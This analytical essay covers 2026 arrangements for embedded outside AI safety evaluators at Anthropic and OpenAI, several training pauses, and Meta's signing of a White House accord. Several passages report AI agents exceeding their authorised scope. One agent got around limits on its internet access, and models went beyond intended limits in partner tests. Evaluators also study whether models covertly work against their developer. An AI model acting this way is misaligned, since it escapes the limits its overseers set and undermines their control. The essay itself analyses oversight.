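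Anthropic acted first. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

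These terms seem to have come partly from negotiation. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the company was expanding an existing relationship.

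Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

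OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. The table below is based on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the NDTV report and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It also includes METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment | No customer data, privileged information or model design |
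| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; interviews only with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| METR at OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
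| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying models' internal workings to monitor and correct training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's control over the evaluators. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators described the same limits in their own announcements.

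ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord. According to thezvi, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. On the evidence so far, OpenAI has done most of what the accord asks for on outside evaluation, but only part of what Altman promised. The adoption is more than symbolic, because Apollo's researchers will be able to study unreleased models and data from their training. But none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

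Some of this would probably have happened without the requests. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had a researcher inside OpenAI to review its monitoring of AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review began on the day OpenAI disclosed the breach and a week before the employees' letter, so OpenAI had probably arranged it before either event. The two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's later terms are better because they allow it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

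Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the evaluators may learn less from interviews than one would expect from their contracts.

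### Why the companies paused

Developers also stopped some of their work in 2026, but none of these pauses has a clear link to an outside request.

In July, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reports. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). An internal rule probably contributed to this second pause, because the framework already required safeguards during development for a model at that level. But the breach had just shown why such safeguards were necessary, so OpenAI might have imposed them without the rule.

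On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's pause probably followed from its own incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company reduced one kind of outside testing shortly before Amodei called for more outside scrutiny, but it had a reason to, since outside tests can also go wrong. Earlier in August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond their intended limits in tests by two outside partners.

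In late September OpenAI paused most remaining work with its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to incidents over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

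On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined in 2025 did not include this among its tracked dangers, so the test results probably influenced the decision more than an existing rule did, unless OpenAI had since added a rule covering it.

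The late September pause and the shelved release both came after Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei, when releasing a model that had failed such tests would have made him look inconsistent. But OpenAI had already paused training several times before Amodei's essay. It also had strong reasons of its own to avoid another breach, and a company can decide that a pause is better than another incident without being asked to pause. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

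These were also decisions by single companies about their own work. They fall short of the coordinated pace that Amodei proposed, and the accord gives the companies no way to arrange one.

### Meta's signature

On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Two weeks later Meta signed the accord, and Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step".

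Zuckerberg had questioned a slowdown, but the accord Meta signed doesn't call for one. It calls for each company to control its own models, which fits his example of Meta delaying Muse by itself. In terms of the decision rule, Meta could sign without withdrawing a position and could decide how much to spend on complying.

Pressure may still have contributed. Refusing would have been conspicuous at a White House meeting where Meta's main competitors were signing, especially after a summer of incidents. But Meta had not joined the government's model review by late June, even though its competitors had and the White House was urging it to. That review required companies to submit models to the government, whereas the accord lets them choose their own auditors. This suggests that the easier terms mattered, but the evidence is inconclusive because the Hugging Face breach came between the two requests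 and made refusing harder.

xAI provides another comparison. Musk endorsed Amodei's call and Zuckerberg doubted part of it, yet both companies signed the accord and neither seems to have named an auditor by early December. So far, their different public positions on slowing down have made no visible difference to what they have done about outside evaluation.

If Meta names an auditor by the deadline, that alone won't show that pressure changed its behaviour, because the accord would let it hire a firm for a short, confidential review. It would be much stronger evidence if Meta gave evaluators the access that METR has at Anthropic, including the right to publish without the company's approval, because the accord doesn't require this and Meta has never promised it.
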